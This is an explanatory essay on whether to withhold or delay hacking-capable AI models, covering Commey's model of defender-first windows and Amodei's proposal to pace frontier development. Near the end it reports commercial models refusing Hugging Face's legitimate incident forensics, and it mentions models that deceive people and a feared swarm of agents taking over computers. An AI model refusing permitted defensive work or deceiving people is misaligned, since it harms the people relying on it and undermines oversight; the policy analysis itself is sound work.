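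Restrictions may also prevent the small early incidents that people learn from. Rescorla notes that users install fixes faster when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, as they did with the Code Red worm. Controlled tests can supply much of the same information without victims. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, for example, showed Mozilla that it had to deliver fixes faster. But tests probably cannot replace all of the motivation that real attacks provide, because a hospital manager can ignore a test result more easily than a break-in at a nearby hospital. Incidents involving weaker public models continue during a restriction and can provide some of that motivation.

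A third concern is that people without early access face a larger jump in capability when a restriction ends. Anderljung and colleagues recommend avoiding large jumps between model generations. If models improve by one step a month, a six-month restriction followed by a general release gives the public six steps at once. The developer can soften the jump by gradually admitting more users and adding safeguards, as Anthropic did over the 26 weeks after April. It cannot control the jump when somebody else publishes an open model, which is a reason to give more defenders practice before that is likely to happen.

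The post about *AI 2027* adds that slowing down could increase misuse, because people would have "longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman". This objection applies more to slowing the development of frontier models than to restricting who uses them. A restriction on use preserves defenders' lead over people with open models, as long as development continues and defenders have access. That lead shrinks if frontier development stops while open models keep improving. A restriction that keeps most defenders out has some of the same disadvantage.

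### The value of waiting before an irreversible release

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so withholding them preserves its choice of whether to publish. Waiting is therefore valuable when the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring 20 units of benefit but has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 units on average, so it looks like a good decision. Now suppose that three months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit to 19 units. The developer would publish only if the model proved safe, which has a 90 percent chance. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 units on average, 7.1 more than publishing today.

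In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile if it forgoes more than about 8.9 units of benefit. It also has no value of this kind if the tests are uninformative, or if the developer would make the same choice whatever the results. To justify another three months of delay, a developer should therefore be able to name the question it is trying to answer and the result that would change its plans.

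This argument is weaker for hosted access, because a developer can tighten filters or close the service if something goes wrong. Waiting still has some value, since the developer cannot undo attacks that have already happened or recover answers that a rival has used to train another model. But uncertainty alone justifies waiting longer to publish weights than to admit another group of monitored users.

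Waiting also becomes less useful once another developer publishes an equally capable model, because withholding the weights then prevents little of the harm. GLM-5.3 made withholding Mythos Preview less useful for the hacking tasks on which the two models matched, but not for the attacks GLM-5.3 still could not complete reliably. By November 2019, comparable models from other developers had removed most of the value of withholding GPT-2.

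## How much is a delay of one or two years worth?

Researchers have no agreed estimate of how much harm a delay of a year or two would prevent. The measured lags are based on when AI models come out, but nobody has timed how long a particular kind of attacker or defender then takes to use them. A mathematical model of the problem shows what researchers would need to measure and how much the answer depends on those measurements. AI developers have been arguing about a different kind of delay, in which they would build the next models more slowly.

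### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint from July that he later revised, starts with a developer that has already built a model useful to both attackers and defenders. The developer can choose one of four policies:

- Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's servers.
- A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights on a set date.
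- Safeguarded open weights go online at once, with refusals trained in.
- Minimally restricted open weights go online at once with few safeguards.

Three groups respond to that choice. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute if the developer shuts them out. Opportunistic attackers grow in number as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations not selected for early access.

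Commey assumes that, under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and distributed defenders each search for an adequate substitute, and that their chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long they have already searched. If attackers find one at a rate of *s* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, their average waits are 1/*s* and 1/*d* years. His illustrative rates of *s* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.70 give average waits of about 12.6 months for attackers and 17 months for defenders.

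When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add together. If theft alone would take a year on average (a rate of 1 per year) and waiting for a rival's release would take six months (a rate of 2 per year), the combined rate is 3 per year and the average wait is four months.

Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, counting later years for less. With a yearly discount rate *r*, attackers' extra access time under a restriction is

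A_s − A_d = (1/r) × [s/(s + r) − d/(d + r)]

This is positive exactly when *s* is greater than *d*, so a restriction gives attackers more access time than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's two rates and a discount rate of 5 percent, attackers get about four months more access time than defenders.

### Why faster attackers do not settle the matter

Publishing a model ends the wait for everyone, including attackers who would otherwise have waited longer or never found a substitute. Publishing is therefore not always justified when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. To compare the gains, Commey considers the probability that each group still has no substitute after *t* years. For attackers, this probability is exp(−*st*), and multiplying it by the model's usefulness to them gives what publication adds to their expected capability at that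 date.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of still lacking a substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 100% |

If the model is equally useful to opportunists, defenders and sophisticated attackers, publishing it helps opportunists most, defenders less and sophisticated attackers least. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends on how much protection or damage each group produces.

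The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, publication has still helped attackers slightly more than defenders (0.68 against 0.61). In another example, defenders find substitutes faster, and publication helps attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders.

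Commey's simplest version of the model has a tipping point. Above a certain attacker rate *s**, publishing the weights beats controlled access:

s* = r × θ/(1 − θ)

Here θ compares two amounts: how far ahead controlled access would be if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute, and all the harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the first day.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the tipping point is. Suppose the harm is 100 units, and the other effects of publishing (wider benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses) are worth a net 10 units in its favour. Controlled access would then be ahead by 90 units if attackers never found a substitute, so θ is 0.9. At a discount rate of 5 percent, publishing is better if attackers would find a substitute within 2.2 years on average. If the other effects are worth only 3 units, publishing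 is better only if attackers would take less than about seven months on average. If their net value is negative, controlled access is better however fast attackers are. So a modest disagreement about the other effects of publishing can matter more than a large disagreement about the delay.

Commey assumes that safeguards on an open model do not slow sophisticated attackers, because they can remove them. The choice between open release with safeguards and without them therefore depends on whether the safeguards deter enough casual misuse to make up for the legitimate work they obstruct.

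### The race inside a defender-first window

Commey counts a window as successful only if the selected defenders finish turning their access into working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate of *m* per year and the window lasts *t* years, the probability of success is

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that somebody wins before the window closes.

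The table uses *m* = 2.5, the middle of Commey's main range, which means that defenders need 4.8 months on average.

| Attackers' average wait | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | 2-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 4 months (s = 3) | 34% | 43% | 45% | 45% |

With a four-month wait, a second year of delay adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, because the race is almost always over by then. Doubling the defenders' speed helps far more, raising the chance of success in a one-year window from 45 to 62 percent. This is consistent with Project Glasswing, where maintainers' capacity to fix flaws limited progress more than the length of their head start did.

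Volunteer maintainers were also much slower than assumed in the table. Between May and November 2026, open-source projects fixed about 100 of the flaws Anthropic had reported each month, while an average of roughly 3,000 awaited fixes. Each flaw was therefore fixed at a rate of about 0.4 a year, not counting the time users took to install the fixes. At that rate (*m* = 0.4), with attackers who need four months, a one-year window succeeds only 11 percent of the time. In Commey's pessimistic example (*m* = 0.5, *s* = 4), the chance also stays at about 11 percent even if the window never closes.

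### If the lag is nearly fixed

The constant-rate assumption simplifies the arithmetic but fits the spread of AI models poorly. At a rate of 3 a year, attackers have a 22 percent chance of finding a substitute in the first month and a 37 percent chance of still having none after four months. Open models have followed closed ones more regularly than this implies, usually within several months and seldom within weeks.

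Suppose instead that every attacker gets a substitute after exactly four months. Any window at least that long then succeeds with a probability of

1 − exp(−2.5/3) ≈ 0.57

This is noticeably better than 45 percent, because no attacker gets access early by luck. But keeping the window open past the fourth month now adds nothing. Reality is probably in between. A few attackers may get in early through a leak, as the chat group with access to Mythos Preview did, while most wait for an open model.

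A fixed lag also allows a rough estimate of what a delay of one or two years is worth. If a restriction really held attackers back that long, defenders would on average have finished the following share of their work by the time attackers caught up.

| Defenders' rate | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2.5 (4.8 months on average) | 57% | 92% | 99% |
| m = 0.4 (2.5 years on average) | 12% | 33% | 55% |

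Fast defenders get most of the benefit in the first year, while slow defenders gain another 22 percentage points in the second. A two-year delay is therefore worth most to the maintainers and small organisations that have tended to get access last. But in under five months, attackers had an open model that came close to Mythos Preview on some tests, so we can't expect a restriction by one company to produce the results in the right-hand columns.

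These shares assume that people keep working at the same rate. Volunteers may leave the hardest repairs until last, and the later months would then achieve less than the table implies. The shares also measure completed work rather than the harm it prevents, which depends on how attackers search for the remaining flaws.

### Parameters that nobody has measured

Commey calls his numbers illustrative and does not claim to have estimated them from data. With his central values, the best defender-first window lasts 1.72 years. This is close to the two-year maximum he imposed, so it may not be a precise answer to how long to wait.

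Defenders' head start also explains little of the result. With *m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95, extending a window from one year to 1.72 years raises the chance of success only from 70 to 72 percent, so most of the benefit of the later months must come from another part of the model, probably from keeping opportunistic attackers out. The best window is usually zero when Commey assumes little opportunistic misuse and always reaches the two-year limit when he assumes a lot.

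He tested the model on three sets of ranges, each with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. The table converts some of his rates into average times.

| Input | Narrow | Main | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed defenders' wait for a substitute | 12–24 months | 10–34 months | 8–60 months |
| Attackers' rate compared with defenders' | 0.6–2.2 times | 0.3–3 times | 0.15–4 times |
| Selected defenders' time to deploy protection | 3–8 months | 3–12 months | 2–24 months |
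| Opportunistic misuse that default safeguards deter | 40–78% | 30–85% | 10–95% |
| Defensive value lost to those safeguards | 7–20% | 4–25% | 0–35% |

Each of the four policies is best for some combinations, but Commey finds that the share for which each one is best depends strongly on the ranges he chooses. Extending a range in the direction that favors a policy can increase its share, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right.

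Some of the ranges already don't match what has happened. Even the widest range puts defenders' average wait at eight months or more, but a technically capable defender could download GLM-5.3 about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The longer wait may still be right for hospitals, which need a finished product, but a single average can't describe both a hospital and a security researcher.

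Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but an open model reaches both on the same day. Suppose such a model arrives after four months on average, and attackers also have a private route that would take a year on average. Attackers then wait three months on average, one month less than defenders. If the two groups searched independently with these average waits, attackers would be first 57 percent of the time and defenders 43 percent. If both are waiting for the same open model, attackers are first only 25 percent of the time, and otherwise both groups get a substitute at the same time.

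People who get a model's weights at the same time may not be able to start using them at the same time. Moonshot recommends at least 64 high-end processors to run Kimi K3, and a criminal gang may be able to rent these more easily than a school district that needs budget approval. In his basic version, Commey assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, but he also tests delays of up to nine months.

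He lists six things that researchers would have to measure before anyone could use the model for a real decision:

1. how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute
2. how long defenders need, and what it costs them
3. how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
4. how many attackers would act only after a public release, and how much harm they would do
5. how much extra protection comes from letting more people take part, and whether attack or defence is cheaper
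6. how often a developer's filters block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception

The last problem has one documented case, from Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 break-in. Staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models on commercial services, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so they finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but even a one-day refusal harms an investigator in the middle of an attack.

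The American government has also tried to speed up the third step. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and reports them to the organisations that can fix them. According to Commey, the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

Commey used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to develop the paper and its code, and he published the code so that others can check the results. His formulas follow from simple assumptions and are easy to verify. They are most useful for showing which assumption an argument about delay depends on.

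### The older problem of disclosing a software flaw

Security researchers have long had to decide how much time to give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. In 2008, the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out the best delay for society in *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure*. Commey notes that his defender-first window has the same structure. The maker's patch corresponds to the selected defenders' protection, and the risk that somebody else finds the flaw corresponds to the risk that attackers find a substitute.

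The comparison is helpful because it suggests calculating the length of a delay from two speeds. In both cases, a longer delay gives defenders more time, but it helps less as it becomes more likely that attackers already know.

A software company with a particular flaw to fix can tell when the fix is ready. But a general hacking model may expose thousands of flaws in programs with thousands of owners, so there is no single day when the work is done. Ending the delay when Microsoft is ready would leave hospitals exposed, and waiting for every hospital would take years.

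An outside researcher who reports a flaw can press the company to act by threatening to publish it. An AI developer, by contrast, sets its own deadline and earns subscription revenue from controlled access whether or not defenders use the time well, so it may restrict a model for too long. Commey points out that it may also publish too early, because open release can attract users and undercut a competitor while the harm from misuse falls on other people. He recommends tying a defender-first release to concrete milestones such as tested patches.

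### Slowing the frontier is a different delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made the much broader proposal that developers should improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that if this gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent the time on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

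That sentence supposes a delay of a year or two. Amodei did not calculate that his proposals would produce one, and he gave no figure for how much the risk would fall.

Commey's model cannot be used to estimate the value of a one- or two-year delay, because it begins after a developer has built the AI system. When a developer withholds a capable system, the developer and a few defenders still have it, whereas during a slowdown nobody has it yet. Elon Musk drew a similar distinction when he endorsed Amodei's essay, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

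Holding back a finished model would not address the incident that worried Amodei most, the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI traced it mainly to a research model the company had never released, as Commey recounts. Limiting which customers can use a model cannot prevent harm that starts inside the developer's laboratory. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

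Defenders don't get better models during a slowdown, but they can fix flaws that existing models have already found. An extra year at their 2026 pace would let open-source maintainers fix about 1,200 more of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Anyone who wanted to exploit the rest would still have GLM-5.3.

### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when more than a thousand people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show those behaviours, so researchers can now study them.

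*The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow down. He would use the time to understand what happens inside models, build up independent auditors and let them practise, automate alignment research, and prepare for biological threats. Auditing and biological defence need people and institutions, so a delay would help them in ways that faster AI research alone would not.

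The policy analyst Samuel Hammond makes a related argument in the same post. Until now, human researchers have been slow enough to leave gaps between new models, which gave people time to test them and adapt. Once AI does all the research, he expects an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which used to take three to six months, at least every 24 hours. He wants developers to agree on artificial gaps. If his forecast is right, even a short gap would delay several generations of models. If AI research speeds up much less, the natural gaps would last longer and the case for artificial ones would be weaker.

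A slowdown also postpones benefits, and the loss could be large if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a year's slowdown postponed those cures by a year, many people would die who would otherwise have lived. The loss would be smaller if medical progress were limited by laboratory work and clinical trials rather than by the models. Supporters of pacing say they still want fast progress. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that of August 2026.

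### Would the proposed measures gain a year?

In his first essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but admitting them gains no time if the company has made no such promise.

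*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic said it would experiment with a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how long such measures would delay two milestones: an AI that can do all of AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026) gives the median delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

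| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He also estimates that postponing one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

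These are forecasts from one group's model, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide. The group also favours a much stronger slowdown. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the 60- to 90-day wait would gain only about two months before AI research is fully automated. Gaining the intended "extra year or two" would take much longer waits or other limits, such as the cap Lifland's group prefers on the computing power companies may use for AI research.

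Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment research has a constant chance of succeeding. If success takes two years on average, one extra year gives a 39 percent chance of success and two give 63 percent. If it takes ten years on average, the chances are 10 and 18 percent. Most of the disagreement about the value of a year therefore comes from disagreement about how hard the problem is. Amodei can reply that partial progress also lowers the risk, which this all-or-nothing example ignores.

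### If rivals keep going

A slowdown by the leaders alone can delay a dangerous capability only until somebody else reaches it. If rivals are six months behind and keep their pace, the world gets the capability at most six months later than it would have, however long the leaders wait. The leaders would also lose their advantage during that time.

The best open models, mostly Chinese, trailed the frontier by four to seven months in Britain's hacking tests. This gap is only a rough guide to the American lead, since both sides may have better unreleased models. Followers would also slow somewhat if they depend on copying the leaders' outputs. But American companies could not gain a year or two on their own unless their real lead is much longer than the measured one.

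Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These would lengthen the lead over China, leaving more time for a slowdown. In his November essay, he rejected stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

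Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Because the lead is shorter than the delay he thinks is necessary, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. This plan risks some of the American lead for a chance at a much longer delay, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely an agreement is.

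Early reactions from the two governments were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". China's response is easy to understand, because agreeing to a slowdown would mean trusting a partner that is also trying to hold it back by limiting chip exports. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which does not slow either of them down but could help if they later need to discuss a slowdown.

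The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in August that a company should stop even without an agreement. He thought the danger had become so great that continuing was irrational for each developer individually, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for the others to stop too. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, was not yet persuaded but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Irving's argument works best among a few American companies whose leaders already say they are worried. OpenAI and Anthropic have matched each other in admitting outside evaluators, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a year's lead.
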